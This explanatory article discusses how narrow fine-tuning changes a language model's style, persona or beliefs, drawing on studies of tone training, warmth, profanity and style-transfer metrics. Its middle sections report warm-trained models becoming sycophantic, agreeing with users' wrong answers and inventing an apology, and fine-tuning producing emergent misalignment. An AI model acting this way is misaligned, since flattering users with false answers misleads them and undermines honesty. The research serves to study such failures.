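# Telling Learned Style from Learned Beliefs in Narrowly Fine-Tuned Language Models

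## Style, belief and persona in a fine-tuned language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. In narrow fine-tuning, the examples all come from one small domain or are of one kind, such as answers to medical questions or letters in the style of a single author. This training can affect the model's behavior well beyond that domain, and it is often hard to tell from the model's new answers what it has learned.

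Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on questions and answers in the voice of Charles Darwin. A user then asks how sunlight reaches the Earth, and the model answers that it travels through the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. Physicists abandoned the idea in the early twentieth century. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses the claim about the aether as a test statement in an experiment on models that play historical figures. The model may have learned a Victorian voice in which "the aether" is a stock phrase, as "the sun rises" is in modern speech. It may be playing Darwin and giving the answer he would have given. Or the training may have changed what the model treats as true about light, in which case the aether should also appear in answers that have nothing to do with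 Darwin.

### What fine-tuning changes

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the basic function of a language model as predicting which tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) are most likely to come next in a given sequence, assuming the sequence comes from the same distribution as the public text of the internet. In symbols, the model computes the distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To produce an answer, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

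In pre-training, an optimiser adjusts the network's billions of weights to lower the average of −log P(next token) over a huge corpus. The resulting base model continues any text with more text of the same kind. Developers then turn it into an assistant by post-training it on dialogues and reinforcing the answers they prefer.

Fine-tuning on Darwin's answers continues this process with new data. The optimiser adjusts the weights to make each token of the training answers more probable. This objective doesn't distinguish the word "aether" from the aether as a claim about physics, and any weight change that makes the answers more probable satisfies it.

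In many experiments, researchers freeze the original weights and train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. The adapter adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA, up to a scaling factor. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. An adapter of rank 64, the rank that Sturgeon and colleagues used for their historical figures, holds about one million, but it can still change more than the model's style. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

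Researchers can examine a model's activations as well as its answers. Activations are the numbers each layer computes for each token as the model processes a text, and everything the later layers do depends on them. Two models can give the same answer but have different activations. For example, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a truth probe, on activations to separate true statements from false ones.

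The other measurement is the log-probability of an answer, which is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has a log-probability of ln 0.1, or about −2.3. This measurement can detect shifts that sampling misses. If the probability of an aether answer rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, ten sampled answers will almost certainly show no change, but the log-probability rises by 2.3. However, log-probability depends on wording as well as content. Training on Victorian prose makes "It is through the aether, I am persuaded, that light is conveyed to us" more likely partly because it makes "I am persuaded" more likely. A fair comparison needs two answers in the same voice that differ only in the claim.

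### Terms

Style is the wording, tone and format of a statement, as distinct from what it asserts. Either can change without the other. "Light needs no medium, my dear sir, and I am persuaded the aether is a fiction" expresses a modern view in Victorian style, while "Light travels through the aether" expresses a Victorian view in plain modern English. Register is the variety of language that fits a situation or kind of speaker, such as clinical, archaic or chatty.

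Framing is how the surrounding text presents a claim, such as plain fact, a report of someone's opinion, or a line in a play. "Physicists in 1870 held that light travels through the aether" is a true report of opinion, so a model that produces it has made no mistake about light.

A persona is a character, with its own voice, knowledge and values, that the model can speak as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes persona from register. Someone may write formally at work and casually with friends but remain one persona, because the same traits and values are behind both kinds of text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defines a persona more strictly, as a stable profile that an observer can identify again, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Many characters that a model can play for a few lines would not meet this definition.

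Philosophers generally use "belief" to mean the attitude of taking something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) lists dispositions commonly associated with believing a claim: to assent to it, to be surprised if it proves false, to accept what follows from it and to rely on it in carrying out plans. By a similar working definition, a language model believes a claim to the extent that it asserts the claim, defends it, reasons from it and represents it internally as it represents true claims.

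A world model consists of such beliefs and the links through which a change in one affects others. Some philosophers compare beliefs to a map, on which moving a mountain north also changes its distance from the coast. Belief in the aether has links of this kind. If the aether carries light, then light cannot cross truly empty space, and the Earth's motion through the aether should affect measurements of light's speed.

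### In what sense a model can believe

Whether the word "belief" fits a language model is in dispute. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett considered a player facing a chess computer too complex to predict from its program. The player does best to ask which move would be most rational given the machine's goals and its information about the board, which amounts to ascribing desires and beliefs to it. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It commits the player to little, since the predictions are the same whether one speaks of beliefs or of "Intentional whatnots". In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. The working sense of "belief" requires only the 1971 position, which Sturgeon and colleagues also adopt, calling their use of the word an operational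 shorthand.

Shanahan and colleagues would not attribute literal beliefs even to a dialogue system. Their example is a model that names France as World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. In their account, the model plays a helpful, truthful character from the standpoint of 2018, and the character, not the model, holds this belief. They still distinguish three ways a model can produce a falsehood. It can make things up, play an honest character while its weights encode wrong information, or play a deceiver. Resampling helps to tell these apart, because invented answers vary widely between samples and wrongly encoded ones hardly vary. So one can distinguish a role the model plays from an error in its stored information without attributing beliefs to the model. However, they discuss base models, and they say it is unclear how reinforcement-based fine-tuning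 affects the role-play picture.

Other writers question whether language models have beliefs at all. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare model generates likely continuations of text and does not inhabit the world in which people find out they were wrong. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, adds that the word "belief" needs less caution as systems gain capabilities. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that models lack the intentions that would give their outputs literal meaning, so a model would make no assertions that it could believe. These arguments apply equally to a model before and after fine-tuning, so they may be right about belief without invalidating a comparison between the two.

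Instability is a more awkward objection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises the question of whether internal representations can count as beliefs if they do not steadily guide behaviour across prompts. If they cannot, then even the working sense of "belief" does not apply to anything in the model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that when a model only talks and takes no separate actions, an observer has little basis for deciding which of two contradictory assertions is its real view.

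*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best evidence on this point. Smolin and Wilder gave models 16 requests (for probabilities, decisions, bets) about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its responses to a case and used that number to predict the rest. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, compared with 50% for guessing, but were much less accurate for weaker models. The cases were uncertain, unlike settled facts such as the absence of an aether, but the results suggest that attributing beliefs to strong models helps predict their responses, and that it is less reliable for the smaller open models on which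 researchers often run fine-tuning experiments.

### A formula for the three possibilities

A simple formula helps to keep voice, character and belief apart:

P(answer | prompt) = Σₚ P(p | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, p)

The sum runs over personas p. P(p | prompt) is the weight the prompt gives to each persona, and P(answer | prompt, p) is the probability that this persona would give the answer. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) write this sum as an integral over a speaker's hidden state, including emotions, beliefs and goals. The hidden variable in *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) may be a style or a task, so the mathematics does not require it to be a character.

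To see style, one has to split the last factor into the claim and its wording:

P(answer | prompt, p) = P(claim | prompt, p) × P(wording | claim, prompt, p)

If the Darwin training taught only a voice, the wording factor changes and the rest stays put. If it selected Darwin, the weight P(p | prompt) moves towards him. If it changed a belief, P(claim | prompt, p) rises for every persona, apart from characters whose part requires them to think otherwise. (A model that treated the aether as real could still play Einstein denying it.)

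A model's answer alone can't show whether training changed which persona it adopts or what its usual assistant persona believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a weight of 0.99 on the assistant and 0.01 on Darwin. The assistant affirms the aether with probability 0.01, and Darwin does so with probability 0.9. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.02. Training that raises Darwin's weight to 0.9 increases this to 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.81. Training that keeps the original weights but raises the assistant's own probability to 0.81 gives 0.99 × 0.81 + 0.01 × 0.9, which is also about 0.81. A prompt that reduces Darwin's weight to zero would distinguish the two models, because the probability would fall to 0.01 in the first and stay at 0.81 in the second.

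The formula is a way of describing the model, and nobody has found it implemented in the network. *R²A* (2026) uses a similar split between selecting a persona and carrying it out, and describes that split as a functional decomposition that need not correspond to separate modules. The formula may also fit assistants less well than base models. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training ties a model to one voice largely regardless of context, which makes it less like a true mixture.

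One could also always redescribe a changed belief as the selection of a new persona, such as "the usual assistant, except that it accepts the aether". Experiments can still establish whether the model makes the aether claim only when it shows Darwin's other traits, or also when it doesn't.

### What each possibility predicts

| Test | New voice | Darwin as persona | Changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
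| Direct question: does light need a medium? | No, in Victorian prose | Yes, where the prompt brings Darwin out | Yes, in any voice |
| Challenge: are you sure? | Gives up the aether readily | Defends it as Darwin would | Defends it about as firmly as ordinary facts |
| Downstream inference: plan a laser link between two satellites | Treats space as a vacuum | Treats space as a vacuum, unless the prompt evokes Darwin | Allows for the aether |
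| Request to drop the character | Was right already, though the prose may stay Victorian | The aether goes, with Darwin's other traits | The aether stays |

Asking the model directly is least useful for telling a role from a belief, for the reason the numbers above illustrate. It is more useful for testing the voice hypothesis, especially when researchers compare the log-probabilities of a bare "yes" and "no", because one-word answers leave little room for style.

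A model's response to a challenge is hard to interpret. It may stand firm because it is playing a stubborn Victorian, or back down because it is giving way to pressure. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found lines of conversation in which models retracted even elementary facts. Researchers therefore need to challenge true statements in the same way and compare the results. It also helps to check whether a model keeps the persona's voice when it retracts the claim. Sturgeon and colleagues observed that models often retracted a historical figure's false claim while still speaking as that figure, which is hard to explain if the training had made the claim part of what the model treats as true.

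Downstream inference is better evidence of belief when the task is far from the training data, as the satellite link is from Darwin's letters, because a question about Victorian optics could itself evoke the Darwin persona. Asking the model to drop the character can also fail, since heavy training may keep the persona in place whatever the user asks. One way to check is to look for Darwin's other traits. If the model still denies all knowledge of DNA, it has not left the role, and its answer about light is little evidence of what it believes.

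The right fix depends on whether the model has learned a voice or a character. An instruction to write plainly or a few examples of modern prose may be enough to change a voice. Developers can change a character by altering what the training examples imply about the speaker. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. They use this to explain why training on insecure code can produce broad hostility, known as emergent misalignment, and why the hostility does not appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The equivalent in the Darwin case would be to put "answer as Charles Darwin would" in every training prompt, so that talk of the aether implies only that the assistant is following the prompt.

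If fine-tuning has changed a model's belief, the developer has to correct both the claim and whatever the model now infers from it, or else remove the adapter and lose everything useful it had learned. If the developer mistakes the belief for a role and instructs the model to speak as a modern assistant, the model will write in modern prose but still treat the aether as real.

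## Training on tone alone and what else it changes

Training aimed only at a model's voice is the simplest case to study, because researchers can keep the facts in the examples fixed and look for other changes. In their guides, model providers recommend fine-tuning for tone and format but warn that it teaches new facts poorly. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, tested both claims on Google's Gemini 1.5 models.

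### Ten tones and the news of 2024

Zhao and colleagues took 1,500 chatbot exchanges about food, films and similar subjects and rewrote the replies in ten tones, including formal, sarcastic, melancholic and sycophantic. They fine-tuned three Gemini 1.5 Pro models for each tone, on 500 to 700 exchanges per model. Models for all ten tones then answered the same new prompts, and another Gemini model tried to match the ten answers to the ten tones. It was correct for 96.3% of the answers and got all ten right 94.7% of the time, compared with about once in 3.6 million attempts by guessing.

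To teach facts, the researchers fine-tuned the same model, whose training data ended in November 2023, on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024. They then asked exam questions, such as what heat index Iba in the Philippines recorded on 28 April 2024. The fine-tuned models got 11% right.

The experiments differed in more than whether they taught style or knowledge, so the apparent gap between the two may have other causes. A tone is one choice out of ten, which takes only a few bits of information, while the articles contained hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone models were also trained and tested in chat, whereas the news models were trained on articles and tested with an exam.

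Zhao and colleagues therefore varied these factors separately. They trained nearly 700 models on 20, 200 or 4,000 facts and gave each model six kinds of test, about 4,000 experiments in all. The facts were numerical, categorical or emotional, and concerned real entities, invented entities or a persona for the model to play, such as a park ranger at Yosemite. The training text came as question-answer pairs, longer conversations, role-play, worked reasoning or Wikipedia-style articles, with about 10,000 characters per fact in every format. To keep the tests fair, they used only questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five when it had the facts in its prompt.

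Question-answer pairs were the best training format for nearly every test. Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst, and question-answer pairs beat them even when the test was to fill a gap in such an article. Numbers were harder to learn than categories. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but the number wrong, as when one gave 912 donors instead of 578. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts grew, even though the training text grew in proportion. With these factors held equal, facts about a persona were not significantly easier to teach than facts about the outside world. The news experiment had combined almost every condition that made facts harder to learn.

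### The continuum argument

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the usual contrast between customising a model and giving it knowledge is "a distinction without a difference". They reason that writing in British English is writing as if one were British, that it is a small step from there to acting like an athlete competing for England at the World Cup, and another small step to acting as if England had won the 2025 World Cup. They equate this last step with learning that England won.

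The chain is a fair description of the training process, since the optimiser makes the example answers more probable at every step. But the final equation holds only if the model acts as if England won in everything it does. An actor in a film about an English victory acts as if England won, but will still give the real result to someone who asks between takes. Similarly, a model that claims the victory only while playing the athlete has not learned that England won. Researchers can check for this by asking in another voice, telling the model to drop the role, or setting a task that depends on the result, such as listing past champions.

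In the formula for voice, character and belief, the early steps change the wording or give more weight to one persona. The last step raises the claim's probability for nearly every persona. These changes can be equally easy to teach, so finding them equally easy to teach is poor evidence that the model learned the same kind of thing each time.

In their persona experiments, for example, Zhao and colleagues taught persona facts only through role-play, because they saw no other sensible way to teach a model a persona. A model that says it knows over 750 miles of Yosemite trails has learned to answer as a ranger would, but nobody would conclude that it believes it is a ranger. If it learns those answers about as accurately as facts about a species of comb jelly, then the two kinds of answer take similar effort to train, regardless of whether the model believes either.

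The researchers also tried to add only facts that didn't conflict with what the models already knew, so the results don't show how hard it would be to make a model accept the aether. The models did poorly at multi-step reasoning with the new facts, even when they could state them on request and had trained on worked examples. The working definition of belief includes reasoning from a claim, so many of the "injected" facts didn't meet it. This may depend on scale, since Zhao and colleagues expect different trends from much larger training sets. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which uses many machine-generated documents written as if one claim were true, is closer to that case.

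### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and that alignment mainly teaches it what form its answers to people should take. This implies that fine-tuning can't do much more than change style. Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2023, when they showed that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a pre-trained model into a good instruction follower. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quotes it in full.

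Later evidence supports part of this. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning mainly shifted the probabilities of stylistic tokens, and other work in which forcing in new knowledge during fine-tuning made models less consistent and more prone to invent facts. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial, which they defined as whatever a base model can gain from changes to its final output layer alone. These changes accounted for much of the improvement in safety and detoxification, but not in mathematical reasoning.

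Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to draw the line at the final layer. They measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P a program that can use those weights. The complexity C is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter. Nobody can compute C exactly, so the experiments give upper bounds on it.

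Some of these bounds are very low. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the pre-trained Olmo3-32B on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. Without such a program, none of the three pre-trained models tested scored above 29.6%. Reaching a pre-trained model's best score took much longer programs, from megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, extending the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little further difference. These results are consistent with a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which post-training makes it easy to reach high scores that pre-training already made possible.

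This gives limited help in telling style from belief, because a false belief can also be a small change. The sentence "Light travels through the aether" takes 256 bits as plain text, one seventeenth the length of the mathematics program. The hypothesis is also about where a model's knowledge comes from, and a fine-tuned model could keep all of that knowledge and still give wrong answers more often.

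### Warm replies and wrong answers

This may be what happens when developers train a model to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer tone. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

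The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the rewriting instructions given to GPT-4o. They told it to preserve all factual details and change only the style, but also to validate the user's feelings and write as the user's "closest and most supportive friend". The last two instructions describe a relationship as well as a tone, so the training may have taught a persona from the start.

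The researchers tested each model before and after training on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical questions (MedQA) and requests that invite disinformation (Disinfo). They used 500 questions from each set except Disinfo, which has 125. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase, after controlling for task and model, was 7.43 points.

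The increase in errors depended on what else the user said. It was 11.9 percentage points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. When the user suggested a wrong answer ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London"), the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models.

Some of the wrong answers read like attempts to smooth over a disagreement. In one example from the preprint, the warm Mistral-Small was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for an earlier mix-up, thanked the user for pointing it out and named John Swinney. The user hadn't pointed out any mistake, and the correct answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded. An Oxford Internet Institute (2026) web page about the study gives another example, in which a user asks whether coughing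 can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls:

- **General ability.** Warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
- **Refusals.** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
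- **Length.** Warm answers were shorter (734 characters against 877), and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
- **Cold tone.** The researchers trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with direct, unemotional replies. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

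The cold control is the most informative. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so if the warm rewriting had introduced factual mistakes, the cold models would probably have learned them too. But training on concise, direct replies may itself help, and Llama-70b did improve after training on the cold ones. The comparison therefore shows that warm training is worse than cold training, but not how the models would have done after training on the original replies.

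### Whether warmth or the training data is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues ran that missing control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They rebuilt the dataset from the same source, enlarging it to 15,870 conversations. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites of them. The table gives each version's change in score from the model before fine-tuning, in percentage points, with the original replies first and the warm rewrites second.

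| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 | −14 / +2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 | +1 / −3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 | −27 / −23 |

On the three tests of factual knowledge, scores fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a mismatch between the long, casual conversations in training and the short factual questions in the tests.

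The result is a serious problem for the claim that warmth alone causes the errors, but it doesn't overturn the earlier study. Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model was the one that lost general ability. Shi and colleagues also trained more heavily, with about five times as many passes over each conversation and twice the learning rate, which could have done enough damage by itself to hide a smaller effect of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer freely, while Shi and colleagues scored TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple choice and TriviaQA by exact match with the reference answer, which penalises correct answers that are worded differently.

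The two teams also mean different things by sycophancy. Shi and colleagues showed the model a user profile that expressed a view, then asked for its opinion on philosophy, language research or politics. Llama already agreed with the user 96% of the time before warmth training, so there was little room for an increase. Most of these questions have no correct answer, so they can't test whether warm models endorse factual errors. The results therefore don't refute the 11-point increase on questions with a wrong suggestion, though that finding also needs a control with the original replies.

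In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained on 4,803 examples closer to the tests, such as mathematics problems, medical questions and counselling requests. After warm training on this data, all three models scored within 3 points of the originals on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, even though none of the training examples came from either test. This is their best evidence that a model can learn a warm tone without becoming less accurate. However, the same warm models' honesty scores fell on MASK, the source of the earlier study's disinformation questions, by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. Training in which the tone varied with the task made the drop smaller for Llama and DeepSeek and improved Qwen's score by 20 points. Uniform warmth therefore seems to make models less honest when someone pushes them to say something false, even if a mismatch between the training data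 and the tests explains much of the loss on ordinary questions.

In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) also ask whether the harm comes from empathy or from how researchers build the data. They pair warm replies with disagreeable users. Training the same models, with the same settings, on original, warm and cold replies and then letting them answer freely would settle the question. Neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues did all of this.

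### Was the knowledge lost or withheld?

Suppose a user suggests that London is the capital of France, and a model trained to sound warm repeats the claim. Training may have damaged the model's stored information about Paris, or the model may still have this information and fail to use it. The training has changed something like a belief only in the first case.

Several results suggest that warmth training leaves much of a model's knowledge intact. When Ibrahim and colleagues put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of changing the weights, some of the same errors appeared, though the effect was smaller and less consistent. Shi and colleagues found that an instruction to be warm reduced Llama's MedQA score from 55% to 43% and halved its score on another set of medical problems. A prompt can't erase anything from the weights, so these errors occurred without any loss of knowledge.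 The effect of sadness is further evidence, because a model that answers a question correctly only for cheerful users still has the knowledge to answer it.

These results don't rule out some loss of capability. The warm models also made more errors on plain questions, which contained no emotion or suggested answer that could explain the errors, and Llama-8b's lower MMLU score looks like a real loss.

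Methods from research on sycophancy could separate the two possibilities. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change in the answer caused by the user's stated belief, and compares answers to the same question with and without that belief. If a warm model answers Paris when the user offers no opinion and London when the user suggests it, it has withheld the right answer. This comparison gives a minimum for withheld knowledge, since a model may also withhold answers to neutral questions.

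Probabilities give a finer measure. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) uses the quantity

log [ P(correct answer) / P(user's wrong answer) ]

and predicts it from the model's activations at the end of each sentence of its reasoning. This ratio could reveal that warm training had moved a confident "Paris" to a near tie, even if the sampled answers were still correct.

Researchers can also look for the right answer inside the network. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) passes the activations after each layer through the model's final output step, as if the network ended there, to get a probability for each answer option at every layer. If a warm model still has the knowledge but doesn't give it in its answer, the right answer should become more probable in the earlier layers, as it does in the original model, and less probable later. That early rise should be missing if the knowledge is gone. The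 paper also uses activation patching, which copies activations from a run on the plain question into a run on the question with the user's opinion. If this restored the right answer in a warm model, the model must still have computed it for the plain question.

Both warmth studies rely on scored answers, and neither makes these internal comparisons. On current evidence, withholding explains the errors that depend on the user's mood or opinion, but the cause of the remaining errors is unknown.

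### Profanity and forum posts

Another weakness of scored answers is that the judge may react to the style itself. The blog post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an experiment with swearing. One model wrote about random Wikipedia topics, and another rewrote the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models screened the rewrites and rejected any that insulted the reader or added speculation. The author then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining 2,000 or so and asked it questions from research on emergent misalignment.

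A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it agreed with human values. It gave very low scores to harmless answers that contained swearing, including 10 for a crude but friendly description of the Svalbard seed vault. A replacement judge, told explicitly to ignore profanity, was less biased but still gave a 0 to an answer in which the model swore at a bored user, asked what was boring them and offered to help.

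The author then read the 75 worst-rated answers and considered only 10 clearly malicious and 2 merely selfish. Relying on the judge would have greatly overestimated how far the model's values had changed. Still, more than vocabulary had changed, because a model trained on the plain versions of the answers gave no malicious ones. When offered a wish, the profane model asked in one answer for the whereabouts of a woman who had left the speaker, and in another for FBI files about the rock band The Doors. It also insulted users, although the training data had been screened for such insults. The author concludes that all the answers fit the kind of person who swears a lot. This fits a change of persona better than a change of style alone, though the evidence comes from one small model and mostly from one person's reading.

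The judge's bias matters for the warmth studies too, because a judge that marks answers down for swearing may also mark them up or down for friendliness. Ibrahim and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their judge against human labels on 470 answers.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the judge, but their results can be just as hard to interpret. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a forum where AI agents write the posts. The model's score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 36.6% to between 18.7% and 23.1%, depending on how heavily they trained it. Training on the same number of ordinary Reddit posts lowered the score to about 21%, so the drop doesn't show that text by AI agents is especially harmful.

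TruthfulQA tests for popular misconceptions, which forum posts often repeat. The model could have come to accept some of them or learned to write like someone who does. The Reddit results slightly favour the second explanation. The score was 20.9% after one pass over the posts and 21.4% after three passes with a larger adapter. If the model had been picking up false claims one by one, more training should have lowered the score further. A quick change of voice or persona would produce most of the fall at once.

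## Separating style from content in texts, activations and adapters

Forum posts mix a style with false claims. Researchers can separate the two by using pairs of texts that differ only in style or only in factual claims.

### One fact in two styles, two facts in one style

| | Plain style | Victorian style |
|---|---|---|
| True | Whales breathe air. | The whale, I need hardly say, breathes air. |
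| False | Whales breathe water. | The whale, I need hardly say, breathes water. |

The two sentences in each row differ only in style, and the two in each column differ only in the claim they make.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a Victorian naturalist's letters and wants to know whether it now accepts that whales breathe water. For each style s, the developer can compute

F(s) = log P(false sentence in style s) − log P(true sentence in style s)

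before and after training. If the model learned only the voice, both Victorian sentences become more probable and F stays about the same in both styles. If F rises by 3 in both styles, the false claim has become about 20 times more probable relative to the true one, whatever the voice, as one would expect from a changed belief. If F rises only in the Victorian style, the claim comes with the voice, which suggests a persona. A single pair proves little, since letters from a sea voyage could make the word "water" more probable everywhere. Researchers therefore average over many pairs. They can do the same with activations, where the average difference between Victorian and plain versions gives a direction for style.

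Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, applied this idea to biomedical abstracts. They had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts, changing only the topic, only the style or only the facts. They then compared the versions' log-likelihoods while fine-tuning GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models on up to a million abstracts. The models mainly shifted in topic and style. These shifts were strongest in the first few tokens of a text, where the models learned them from 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. Training as little as 0.02% of the parameters was enough to produce them. The models learned facts slowly, and low-rank adapters hindered this learning.

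Part of this gap comes from the data, because the abstracts share one academic style but each contains different facts. The false versions can also be oddly worded. One describes a tumour made of "inexperienced femoral cells", a phrase to which a model may assign a low probability regardless of what it has learned about tumours.

### Measuring whether only the style changed

Checking rewrites like these is a standard problem in text style transfer, the task of changing a text's style while keeping its content. Researchers usually measure style strength (whether the text has the new style), content preservation (whether it keeps its meaning) and fluency. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) describes the common methods. Researchers measure style strength with a classifier trained on the target style. They measure content preservation with BLEU, which counts short word sequences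 that two texts share, or with the similarity of the texts' embeddings, which are vectors that summarise them. They measure fluency with perplexity, which is high when another language model finds the text improbable. Perplexity can mislead when the style is far from that model's training data, so it may penalise good Victorian prose.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, describe a worse problem with the usual measures of content preservation. These measures compare a rewrite with its source without allowing for the intended change of style, so a rewrite that changes the style a lot but keeps the facts scores lower than one that changes little but adds a factual error. In one example, the source headline says that China's president lunches with Brazil's. A more positive version says that the "Great Presidents" are strengthening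 ties over lunch. Another version stays closer to the original wording but replaces Brazil's president with the first lady.

Pauli and colleagues built 500 test cases on this pattern, and many similarity measures showed no correlation with human judgments of content preservation. They propose asking a language model how probable each token of the rewrite is under three instructions: rewrite the source in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The score is

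C = (1/n) Σᵢ log max(pᵢ(style), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat))

where n is the number of tokens. "First lady" is improbable under all three instructions and lowers the score, while "Great" is probable when the instruction asks for a more positive style.

Embeddings can fail almost completely on this kind of test. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, gave an embedding model 8,327 short texts, each with a faithful rewrite in another style and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as beryllium for magnesium. The model rated the false near-copy as more similar to the original in 99.58% of cases. The faithful rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which explains some of this result. After training on such triplets, the model still rated the false copy as more similar in about 71% of cases. A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that a fine-tuned model's answers differ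 from the original model's only in style.

### Why the separation may have no unique answer

Parallel data contains the same content in more than one style, like the rows of the whale table. Non-parallel data contains separate collections, such as Victorian letters and modern textbooks, which differ in content as well as style. Most real data is non-parallel, and it may not be enough on its own to determine what counts as style.

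*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains a theorem of Locatello and colleagues to this effect. Suppose two hidden variables generate every text: content c and style s, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u = (c + s)/√2 and v = (c − s)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that uses them as its "content" and "style" can generate exactly the same texts with the same probabilities, although each variable mixes the real content with the real style. Researchers therefore can't tell which pair is right from text alone, however much of it they have. The theorem extends this argument to much more general distributions, so researchers have to add labels, paired examples or assumptions.

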